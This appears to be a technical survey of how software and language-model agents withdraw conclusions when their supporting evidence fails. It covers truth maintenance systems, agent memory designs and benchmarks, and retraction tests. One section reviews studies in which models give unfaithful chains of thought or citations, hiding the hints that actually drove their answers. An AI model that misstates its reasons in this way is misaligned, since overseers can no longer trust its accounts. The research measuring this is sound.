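The team releases version 2 unless it releases version 1.9, announces version 2 if it releases it, and releases version 1.9 unless it has announced version 2. Two labellings follow these rules, one in which "release 2" and "announce 2" are in and another in which only "release 1.9" is in. Which one the procedure produces depends on the order in which it visits the statements.

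A program can therefore change its decision even though its information ends up the same. Suppose it has settled on version 2, and a maintainer enters "release 1.9" as a fact by mistake and then removes it. All three statements become unknown. If the program then happens to visit "release 1.9" first, it marks that statement "in" and version 2 "out".

De Kleer notes that these exceptions force a truth maintenance system to solve a constraint problem. Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that deciding whether a set of justifications has any acceptable labelling is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether one still exists after a single addition to a set that had one. Beck found that even when an acceptable labelling exists, the procedure can loop if it visits the statements in an unlucky order. Shuffling the order on each attempt gets it out of the loop. If the justifications have no out-lists, there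 is exactly one labelling and none of these difficulties arise.

Doyle's method for repairing contradictions also creates loops, and it cannot repair every contradiction. When the scan report names build 41 and the review names build 42, Doyle's program traces the contradiction back through its support, but it searches only for beliefs that rest on an absence and treats everything else as correct. Since *s* and *r* are plain premises, it would find nothing to withdraw and would stop with the contradiction still in place.

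The team could instead enter *s* with the exception "unless the scan report is wrong" and *r* with the exception "unless the review is wrong". The program would then record that *s* and *r* cannot both hold, and add two justifications, one concluding that the scan report is wrong if *r* is in, and the other that the review is wrong if *s* is in. These form a loop with two possible labellings, so the order in which the program visits the nodes decides which document it drops, but "safe" stays in either way.

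### Deleting and rederiving

The same task arises in databases when the result of a query is stored, as a *view*, and the underlying tables change. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes algorithms that compute only the changes to the view, which often takes less computation than rerunning the whole query. One of them stores a count of the alternative derivations of each row and deletes the row when the count reaches zero, as the count for "safe" would after the loss of *k*.

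Circular rules can make such counts infinite. For views defined by such rules, Gupta and colleagues use *delete and rederive*, or DRed. *Maintaining views incrementally* (2015), a set of reading notes on their paper, describes it as deleting more rows than necessary and then rederiving some of them. When *s* is lost, DRed deletes "safe" and "release", rederives "safe" from *r* and *k*, and restores both conclusions.

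Doyle's procedure closely resembles DRed, but it marks conclusions "unknown" instead of deleting them. It also follows only current support. If the review had been the current support for "safe", losing *s* would have changed nothing else, whereas DRed would still have deleted "safe" and restored it. With either method, the agent must not read the record before the update finishes, or it will find a conclusion missing that is about to be restored.

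With de Kleer's labels, the program drops every environment that contains the failed assumption and keeps the conclusion if any environment remains. It doesn't need to withdraw anything provisionally, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the steps, but the program has to compute the labels beforehand.

### When the failure is far from the conclusion

All these methods assume that a record of dependencies exists and that the program can search all of it. Language-model agents usually lack both. Wang and colleagues explain in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* why this leads to leaks. An agent's memory may hold thousands of entries, but the language model receives only a few that seem relevant to the current request. In their example of the library that depended on a revoked key through a model, the notice mentioned only the key. The later request mentioned only the library, so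 the search for relevant entries missed the notice.

A better model can't solve this by reasoning harder. Imagine two memories that differ only in whether the key has failed, and suppose that the entries retrieved for the library are the same in both. The model sees identical text, so before making any check it must decide the same way in both cases. Publishing is wrong in one case and holding back is wrong in the other. (Zhao's argument about incomplete logs has the same form.)

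Tether records the reasons for a verdict when the agent reaches it, because they are usually in view then: someone has just pasted the build log, or the memory has just retrieved it. The model that writes the memory adds to each verdict a list of the exact versions it derives from. Before showing a passing verdict to the agent, ordinary code follows these lists through the whole memory. If it reaches anything that has failed, is unsettled or has a newer version on record, it shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. "Unsettled" corresponds to Doyle's "out".

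To test this, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a program that generates invented histories of software releases, research projects and factory parts. A simulated user pastes in records and later mentions failures, sometimes only in passing. The agent then receives requests to publish several objects. It can pay for a check that reports whether an object currently passes, but not why. The main test had 60 worlds and 2,903 publication decisions. The agent was OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, instructed to reuse whatever the memory already established. The systems compared included Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti, three published memory systems for agents.

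| Memory | Published despite a failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with every verdict reset after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The first column covers only objects that had not failed themselves but depended on something that had. When the memory stored facts separately, the error rate rose from 55% when the failure was one step away to 71% at three or more steps. Across 1,364 such objects, Tether cut unsafe publications from 844 to 4. It used 37% fewer checks per request than checking everything. Resetting every verdict was equally safe for these objects but required 32% more checks than Tether, because the agent also had to recheck everything unrelated to the failure.

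Distance explains most, but not all, of the errors with separate facts. When the agent decided from a stale verdict, it published 645 times out of 657 with nothing about the failed object in view, and still published 199 times out of 318 with something about it in view. Showing the entire memory to both the model that wrote it and the model that read it lowered the overall rate only to 25%. Graphiti has a further problem, because it retires a fact when a newer one contradicts it, and a revoked key does not contradict "the library passed".

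Wang and colleagues also tried using Tether's dependency lists in other ways. Giving the agent the upstream entries and letting it work out the consequences raised the unsafe rate from 0.3% to 2.6%. Storing the withdrawals permanently, instead of recomputing them at each read, raised the rate from 0.3% to 2.0%. This increase occurred because the model writing later entries then read values nobody had stated and left more failed objects marked as passing.

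### Missing links

Tether's low error rate depends on receiving a relation and its verdict together. In another test, the user sometimes stated the relations in a separate session. The error rate rose to 9.4% when this came one verification session before the verdict, and to 22.1% when it came two sessions after. Propagation still worked where the memory held every link between the failure and the object. In those cases the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects, compared with 40 of 81 where a link was missing. A-Mem and Graphiti stayed at 2–3% in this test, but only because the agent checked nearly everything. When Wang and colleagues told it to rely on memory, it published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

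The model that writes the entries matters as much as the timing. With the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether's rate was 30%. That model did not record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, so the program couldn't propagate them.

The team also replayed 24 real security advisories for Go libraries. When the user asked the agent to recheck the affected library, an agent whose memory stored separate facts published 62% of the objects that depended on it, and an agent with Tether published none. When the user mentioned an advisory in passing and gave only a range of versions, both agents usually missed that a stored version fell within the range. The agent with Tether still published none of the dependent objects, but only because Tether treats any newer version as a reason to recheck. Without that rule, the agent would have published 54% of them.

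The newer-version rule also causes over-deletion. In the main test, it withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts about objects that still passed. A fresh check doesn't clear the withdrawal, so the agent has to run another one each time it needs that verdict.

A more basic form of over-deletion comes from what Tether takes a verdict to mean:

```
a version passes  =  its own status is good  and  every version it depends on passes
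```

The formula has no "or". If the library agent used Tether, it would list *s*, *k* and *r* together, so losing *s* would make "safe" unsettled despite the review. FALLOUT's worlds follow the same formula, so the test could not show how often this happens. The problem could be common where conclusions have alternative support, as some did in Chae and colleagues' supply-chain test.

### A dependency map for conversations

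In a conversation, too, a language model may rely on an assumption that the group has already dropped. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks for this. A language model first translates each remark into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting, undermining or revising a claim. Ordinary code then applies these operations to a *dependency map*, which records what each claim rests on and whether the claim is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

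To check a reply, the program starts from the record of the reply's claim and follows every dependency. It accepts the reply if every record it reaches is active or resolved. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the map, because the program never needs to visit a record or link twice. The check doesn't need to call a language model.

He et al. prove that the check accepts a reply exactly when all its recorded support stands. They also prove that a query about a withdrawn premise returns exactly the claims with a recorded path to it. Once those claims are removed, the remaining claims in good standing do not attack each other, in Dung's sense. These guarantees are about the map, so they hold even if the language model has recorded the wrong links in it.

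A path to a withdrawn premise does not always mean that a conclusion has lost its support. If a single record for "safe" lists *s*, *k* and *r*, losing *s* makes it ungrounded. But the design allows two records for the same claim, one resting on *s* and *k* and the other on *r* and *k*, and then only the first would fail. To survive the loss of *s*, the release would also need two records, one for each version of "safe", because a single record that listed both would fail if either did.

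Most of the experiments measured how well models answer questions when the map selects their evidence. In ReviseQA, a model re-evaluates a conclusion after each of seven edits to the premises. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16% of cases when given the full text, 24% with ordinary retrieval and 35% with the map. Another test used a long list of facts in which many later entries replaced earlier ones, and some questions required combining several facts. Across five models, accuracy on those questions rose from 4–13% with retrieval to 64–74% with the map. In open-ended conversations, the map helped only on questions whose evidence had later been revised.

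GPT-4o, from 2024, was the strongest model answering the questions, so current models may gain less. The design is meant to catch ungrounded replies, but the experiments didn't measure how often its check would do so.

He and colleagues separately tested the retraction query on 64 what-if scenarios, using the correct dependencies. Following only direct links found the right set of affected steps in 13 scenarios, while following indirect links as well found it in all 64. This result does not show that the method spares conclusions with independent support, since it would have flagged any that were downstream. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, so the advantage of code on such short chains is mostly speed and predictability. A query took less than a microsecond in a conversation of 2,000 turns.

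### Withdrawn but still on file

An agent may need a belief after it has gone out of date, for instance to explain why it approved a release last month. *PACMI* therefore never deletes a memory, and gives each one of four states:

- *Active*: the agent can rely on it now.
- *Needs verification*: something it depends on has changed.
- *Historical only*: it is mainly for questions about the past.
- *Superseded*: newer evidence has replaced it.

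A language model decides which memories the new evidence replaces, and these become superseded. Code then follows the dependencies. It marks a claim that a superseded memory supported as needing verification, and a decision that used the claim as historical only. If several paths reach the same memory, it gets whichever state is furthest down the list of states. The states raise or lower a memory's rank in searches without excluding it. In the tests, about a third of the entries retrieved for questions about the present were still stale or affected.

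When *s* fails, "safe" would need verification, even with the review in place, because an intact path from *r* can't cancel the effect of the broken path from *s*. Before anyone had found out whether "safe" still held, the release decision would become historical only, which seems like the wrong order.

*PACMI*'s test has 100 cases, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. *PACMI* answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for a simplified version of A-Mem. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact was still true, which *PACMI* handles with an extra model call that looks for such assumptions. A method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of the historical questions correctly, which is a good argument for keeping the original memories.

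The evidence for propagation itself is weaker. Without propagation, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). *PACMI* suggests the difference was small because, with so few memories, the search nearly always returned the new evidence, so the model could detect the change without propagation. FALLOUT shows what can happen when the model can't. *PACMI*'s developers also supplied the dependencies by hand, and every case had the same chain of three memories, with no downstream conclusion that should have survived.

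### Which conclusions survive

*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. In one of its six tasks, an event such as a contaminated sample invalidates a piece of evidence, and the system has to identify which conclusions no longer hold and which still have independent support. A program generated each case from a graph of dependencies and computed the correct answers from that graph.

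Across all six tasks, no system working from the case files exceeded 22.4% accuracy, while models given the dependency graph reached 54.6%. These figures include tasks about timing and imagined alternatives, which remained hard even with the graph. On the invalidation task alone, accuracy was 18.2% for the best model reading the full file and 81.8% with the graph, so most of the difficulty in that task was in finding the dependencies in the prose. Models still made some errors with the graph, which suggests using code for propagation once the graph exists. The best systems here, gpt-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better.

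The four memory systems tested did relatively well on this task, scoring between 0.49 and 0.71 on a scale that gives partial credit. The best model reading the full file scored 0.36. Moharir and colleagues found no single design that did well on all six tasks.

For the library, the methods lead to different results:

| Method | What it stores for "safe" | When *s* fails | When *k* fails |
|---|---|---|---|
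| Separate facts | Only the verdict | Keeps it, without knowing why | Keeps it (a leak) |
| Doyle's relabelling | Both justifications | Keeps it, through the review | Withdraws it |
| Delete and rederive | The rules and remaining facts | Deletes it, then restores it | Deletes it |
| Labels | {*s*, *k*} and {*r*, *k*} | Keeps it | Withdraws it |
| Tether | One list: *s*, *k*, *r* | Rechecks it | Rechecks it |
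| Dependency map, one record | One list: *s*, *k*, *r* | Treats it as ungrounded | Treats it as ungrounded |
| *PACMI* | Links from *s*, *k* and *r* | Marks it for verification | Marks it for verification |

For many agents, it makes little difference whether a "safe" verdict is kept or rechecked. Tether's extra caution adds almost no delay if the check is a two-minute scan, but it adds three weeks if the only acceptable check is another outside review. Tether could store a separate list for each route to a verdict and withdraw the verdict only when every route contained a failure.

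But the model writing the memory would then have to classify two premises as alternatives or joint requirements. Recording alternatives as requirements leads to an unnecessary check, which is less serious than recording requirements as alternatives, because then the agent may publish a library whose key the publisher has revoked. Where the source doesn't make clear how the premises combine, the single list is safer.

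## How reliably language models state and revise their reasons

Updating methods assume that the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the conclusion. If the library agent has stored "safe, from *s* and *k*", Doyle's procedure will correctly trace the effects of losing *k*, but it cannot test whether the agent reached "safe" from *s* and *k*. Doyle's problem solvers could report the facts they had used, but the reasons a language model writes down may have little to do with how it reached the conclusion.

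A record is *faithful* if its stated reasons are the ones the conclusion actually depended on. Suppose the agent called version 2 safe because the changelog said "no known security issues", but then listed *s* and *k* because a careful agent would give those reasons. If the publisher later admits that the changelog was wrong, the program will find no conclusion recorded as depending on it.

This can do harm even though *s* and *k* support "safe" however the agent reached that verdict. A proof would hold regardless of how the agent found it, but *s* and *k* are fallible reasons, and an agent that settles on a verdict first and looks for reasons afterwards will often find some for a wrong verdict too. The maintainer also needs to know which other verdicts the changelog influenced.

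### Early tests of stated reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models often followed this pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

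In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or put mistakes into it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after seeing only the first lines of its reasoning, the remaining lines probably did not produce the answer. The amount of such after-the-fact reasoning varied widely between tasks and often grew as models became more capable. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that the finding about more capable models came from a single family of models, in which faithfulness on eight multiple-choice tests rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell.

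An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the written steps, but it does not show that the steps were false. A capable model may solve an easy problem without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore examines separately whether a mistake inserted into the reasoning carries through to the answer.

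### Newer measurements

Many later studies plant a hint in a question, pick out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported a clear advantage for models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one kind of hint in 59% of the answers that hint had changed, though it never mentioned another kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, mentioned no kind more than 7% of the time. Later that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

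*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. No single figure describes how faithful language models are, so a team would have to measure its own model.

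In a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged using a hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of final answers. An agent that saves only the final answer would lose most of these acknowledgements. The rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

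A model's account of its method can look sincere and still be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" working alongside ordinary addition in the network. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include only the causes that matter to the answer and how they relate, not every internal computation, and a justification record needs about the same.

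*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a model's answers by checking what they predict. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the parameter names caused the error. When the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Their system runs thousands of such investigations on ordinary user requests, for one or two dollars each.

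Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of request they had not trained on. But a different model trained on the same data predicted these changes just as well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. They also trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weak models predict the outcome of an edit but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. For the library agent, this suggests that rerunning the assessment without the changelog gives better evidence than asking the agent whether the changelog mattered.

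### Citations and measured influence

Many systems retrieve passages for a question, and a language model then writes an answer with a citation for each sentence. These citations seem easier to check than reasoning, because a reader can open the source. But *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that happens to agree. Such a citation is correct but not faithful, because the passage did not influence the answer.

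Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when given passages to cite. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the old value, and from the passages if it gave the new one. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Within one family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models still attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory.

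The rates depend on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the date was changed by two to five years and in 16.3% when it was changed by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in the family gave a more useful answer that included both the altered date and the one it remembered, and said the source looked wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but part of the failure here must lie with the checker. It missed the conflict even in the edited passages, none of which contained the date from memory.

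In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether copying words from a model's answer into another passage would change which passage it cited. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. About one citation in seven moved this way on two of three Wikipedia-based tests, and about one in eleven on the third. Three agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers showed no detectable improvement, though the test could have missed one smaller than about seven percentage points.

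A useful system would report these properties separately. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, distinguish three:

- *Correctness*: the answer matches the known answer.
- *Citation fidelity*: the cited documents match those that the test's annotations list as supporting evidence.
- *Influence*: the answer or its citations change when the system removes a document and generates the answer again.

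On 7,405 questions that need facts from more than one document, a small model answered 53.5% correctly, while its average citation score was 71.6%. It often found the right documents but gave an answer that the scoring program rejected, sometimes perhaps only because of the wording. A single combined score would not have shown this.

The evidence on influence comes from one worked example, because Faizan and Alharthi turned off the influence measurement for the full run. Removing each of ten documents in turn would have increased the computation about elevenfold. In the example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the right two documents. The system then labelled one of those two as weakly influential and seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

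The scores make those labels less striking. The influence score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on how many words of the answer change when a document is removed. The average over the ten documents was 0.97, so even the "weak" cited document must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed almost every word, which suggests that the score reflected rewording as well as real dependence. The three-way separation is still worth keeping, but the influence measure needs to compare the verdicts before and after removal, such as "safe" and "safe", rather than their wording.

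### PolyGraph: labels written by the model

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, asks a model for its reasons in a form that a program can test. The system, PolyGraph, reads documents and builds a *knowledge graph*, a store of entities and the relations between them. In the main test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet built one from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of them since retracted. The graph held 24,381 items of four kinds:

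- claims taken from the abstracts;
- *entity merges*, which are decisions that two names, such as MAPK and ERK, refer to the same thing;
- relations that follow from the claims and merges by published rules;
- summaries of groups of related entities.

The model must write a support label in the same call that creates a merge or summary. As in de Kleer's system, the label lists alternative support sets, here made up of statements from particular documents. When someone withdraws a document, a program keeps every item that still has a support set with no statements from that document. This takes 1 to 21 milliseconds for the whole graph and needs no further model calls.

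De Kleer's program computed its labels from recorded justifications, whereas these labels are the model's own account of its reasons, so Choudhary audits them. Choudhary deletes the withdrawn evidence, shows the model its earlier conclusion and the remaining evidence, and asks five times whether it would still reach that conclusion, because its answers vary. The conclusion counts as alive if the model reproduces it at least four times, dead if it does so at most once, and undecided otherwise.

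Choudhary tried two deletions, one of the retracted papers and one of every statement that used a relation judged unsound. The table gives the share of decided items for which the label matched the audit:

| What the label covers | Retracted papers | Unsound relation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entity merge | 68% (13 of 19) | 85% (22 of 26) | Mostly leaks |
| A summary, with one flat list | 33% (2 of 6) | 36% (8 of 22) | All leaks |
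| A summary, with sets that each support all of it | 100% (7 of 7) | 90% (19 of 21) | Over-deletions only |
| One sentence of a summary | 100% (61 of 61) | 88% (106 of 121) | Some of each |

Some of these counts are very small, although they include every merge or summary that the deletion affected. Ten further deletions of randomly chosen papers gave more reliable figures for the first two kinds of label. Labels leaked in 18% of 238 merges and 41% of 109 summaries. The retracted papers were apparently a harder case for summaries than randomly chosen papers.

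### Why the form of the label matters

The flat labels failed mainly because the prompt asked for the facts behind each sentence, but the program treated each set of facts it received as enough to support the whole summary.

Suppose the library agent writes a note with two sentences, "Version 2 is safe. Its licence allows commercial use." It lists {*s*, *k*} as support for the first sentence and the licence file for the second. The whole note needs both. If the program stores them as alternatives, the licence file will be enough to keep the whole note, including the claim that version 2 is safe, after the publisher revokes the key.

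Choudhary next asked only for sets that each supported the entire summary. The leaks disappeared, but the model then listed hardly any alternatives. Only one of the 35 touched summaries had a label that predicted survival, so the program would have deleted nearly all of them. With one label per sentence, the program could delete only the unsupported sentences, which preserved at least part of 33 summaries.

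Part of that improvement came from sentences that were easier to label. When asked to label every sentence, the model wrote 857 sentences averaging seven words, compared with 181 averaging 16 before. The labels on 548 of the new sentences each listed a single source statement, which leaves little room for error. Short, separate claims suit a release checklist, but they might irritate someone who wanted a readable account of the library's history.

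How often labels leak also depends on which model writes them. When the stronger Claude Opus built the graph, its flat summary labels leaked in 8% and 50% of cases, compared with 67% and 64% for Sonnet. On a second collection of documents, US Supreme Court opinions, merge labels matched the audit about as often as before, while flat summary labels matched it in 44% and 13% of cases. Merge labels did better than flat summary labels in every setting, and nearly all the errors in flat summary labels were leaks.

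Imperfect labels were still much better than none. Choudhary ran 300 searches on the cancer graph and counted how often the top ten results included an item the audit had judged dead. After the retractions, the rate was 32.2% with no cleanup. Deleting only the claims taken directly from the retracted papers, which Choudhary says is what current systems do, lowered it to 28.0%. Following all the labels lowered it to 0.8%, and also deleting every touched summary, whatever its label, lowered it to 0.4%. Almost no valid results disappeared. Choudhary estimates that writing the labels cost about 30 cents for the whole graph.

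### Why rebuilding the graph is no substitute

If a maintainer skips the labels and has a language model rebuild the graph without the retracted papers, they can't reliably tell which changes the retractions caused, because much of the graph would change even if those papers were kept. This method would work with a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Removing the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248, presumably because the system stores the model's answers and could reuse many of them. The two builds from identical abstracts had no summaries in common, so if a summary is missing after a rebuild, the maintainer can't tell whether it depended on a retracted paper or the model wrote something different.

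The audit avoids this by testing one item at a time while the rest of the evidence stays fixed. The figures are also the reason the model has to write the label when it creates the item. A later run may rely on different evidence, so it can't show what the first run relied on.

### What the audit cannot detect

Midway through the study, the program that called the model printed a notice that the account had reached its usage limit. The system treated the notice as an answer, stored it and returned it for 1,123 prompts. Two builds extracted nothing, but their summary statistics looked normal. One was about to serve as the second build in the comparison above, where its empty graph would have greatly inflated the number of differences.

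A simple check caught the problem by blocking the system from saving an empty graph when there were documents to read. It missed 13 refusals from a content filter, which the system had also stored as answers and Choudhary found only later. An audit of the model's reasons would not have found either fault, because the model had never produced those outputs.

A more basic limit is that the audit measures whether the model would still produce an item, not whether the remaining sources support it. Suppose the library is famous and the publisher revokes its key. When asked again without *k*, the model might still call version 2 safe because of the library's good reputation in its training data. The audit would then count "safe" as alive and count a label that correctly predicted its loss as an over-deletion.

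Choudhary tried two changes that might have reduced this problem. Using Opus as the auditor made little difference, because it agreed with Sonnet on more than 90% of the decided items. Hiding the earlier conclusion from the model made the audit of merges more lenient, and the models then seemed to judge whether two names meant the same thing by how the names looked and what they already knew. People would have to read the remaining sources to settle whether an item still has support, which Choudhary had not yet arranged. The model's own behaviour may be a good enough standard for deciding what to keep in an ordinary search index, but it isn't good enough for a security decision.

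### Revising after support is withdrawn

Faithful records would matter less if models could reconsider their conclusions well by themselves. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. In one example, A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again.

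B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other cases the candidate with priority has a lower score, so the answer should change. All ten models answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same.

This is over-deletion, and models varied widely around the averages. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in 17% of the cases where it should have, and Llama-3.1-8B in 91%. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, some models left that candidate out of their written reasoning altogether and compared only the others. This suggests that they treated "no longer has priority" as "no longer eligible", a mistake that resembles the confusion between "out" and "false" that Doyle complained of.

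Park and colleagues also adapted three existing tests, two of logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter) and one of keeping track of a changing situation (bAbI). The table gives accuracy when the answer should stay the same:

| Test | Before withdrawal | After, answering directly | After, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
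| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% |

The models were already weak on the two logic tests, so difficulty with withdrawal only partly explains their low scores there. On bAbI, direct answers were less accurate when the answer should change (56.4%) than when it should stay, so over-deletion is not universal. Brief reasoning improved accuracy on all four tests when the answer should stay. On the priority task, it slightly lowered accuracy when the answer should change, from 93.1% to 91.8%.

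Telling the models what to do helped much less. Park and colleagues gave five of them instructions, such as to review the remaining evidence before answering. Across the four tests, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. On FOLIO, the instruction to review the evidence slightly lowered accuracy.

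Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, worked far better. All five models then got about 99% or more of the priority cases right when the answer should stay the same. On the other three tests, training on the same kind of problem raised accuracy in such cases by an average of 31 to 53 points. Training on the priority task alone raised it by an average of only 2 to 6 points on those tests, and one model lost 11 points on FOLIO. The models probably learned a good deal about each type of problem but only a little about withdrawing conclusions in general.

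These results are compatible with the leaks in Wang and colleagues' tests of agent memory, where the notice of the failure was usually out of view when the agent had to decide. Park and colleagues put the withdrawal in front of the model, which then tended to overreact. An agent could easily make both mistakes, dropping "safe" when someone mentions the withdrawn scan and keeping it when the key fails somewhere else in its records.

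Larger current models may do better on such short problems, since none of the ten models was close to the leading systems. The results are a better guide to the small models a team might use to maintain an agent's memory cheaply.

### What training transfers

In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) looked more closely at what fine-tuning teaches. An agent in a simulated purchasing office has prepared several actions that each depend on stated evidence and permissions. Events then remove or restore some of this evidence and these permissions. At every step, the agent chooses among eight options for each action, including proceeding, withdrawing, resuming and *narrowing* (carrying out a limited version).

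Abouzahra trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 3,000 scenarios in which no action had alternative support. The model withdrew 26 of 34 actions that should have continued because another route still supported them, even though the prompt stated the rule about alternatives and gave a worked example. Three models trained on an enriched set that included alternative routes withdrew at most one of the 34.

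Models without this training withdrew none of the 34 actions that should have continued, but they rarely withdrew anything, making at most 6% of the withdrawals that the rules required. They would have scored perfectly on a test containing only actions that should continue.

The enriched training also had drawbacks. In 19 cases, the agent had to narrow the last of several actions that were acceptable separately but not in combination. Neither training set included such a case. The trained models handled between none and three correctly, while two somewhat larger models without the training handled 13 and 14.

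There was a similar trade-off with permissions. In the simulation, some permissions end when the one above them ends, and others continue. The models with enriched training correctly withdrew between 26 and 41 of the 55 actions whose permission had ended, compared with 13 for the model trained on the original set. But they kept only 6 to 9 of the 18 actions whose permission still stood, while the model trained on the original set kept 12. The enriched training made the models withdraw more actions, but it didn't make them better at distinguishing the two kinds of permission.

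Abouzahra trained each model only once, and the enriched set differed from the original in several ways, so the study can't prove that the examples of alternative support caused the change in results. They are the most likely cause, because no other change introduced alternative support. An earlier version of the original training had also led models to withdraw 15 or 16 of 34 such actions.

For the library, a fair test would pair cases that look alike but need opposite responses, such as the loss of *s*, after which the agent should keep "safe", and the loss of *k*, after which it should withdraw it. An agent that responds the same way every time would fail one of the two. The team should then repeat the test with kinds of dependency that were not in the training data, because Abouzahra's models got worse on those while their overall scores improved.

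## Using recorded conditions when AI systems make decisions

If the library agent learns of a flaw after uploading version 2, it can retract "safe" at once, but users keep the copies they have already downloaded. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a program can always roll back an agent's beliefs by cutting text from its context, but it can only partly undo the agent's changes to the outside world. A condition attached to an action is therefore most useful before the agent acts.

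### Four points at which a condition can act

Suppose a maintainer approves the release on November 30, and the agent plans to upload version 2 the next morning. What the agent can do about a security advisory depends on when the advisory opens and whom it affects:

| Point | The advisory in the library example | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision enters the record | It opens before the maintainer approves | Refuse to record "release version 2" |
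| At the moment of action | It opens between approval and upload | Stop the upload |
| While the decision is in force | It opens a week later, and new users are still downloading version 2 | Stop offering version 2 |
| Afterwards | The same advisory affects people who have already installed version 2 | Warn them and publish a corrected version |

The gap between approval and upload is easy to overlook because the decision looks settled. The release record drawn up earlier requires a search for advisories ten minutes before upload, but even that search would miss an advisory opened five minutes before upload.

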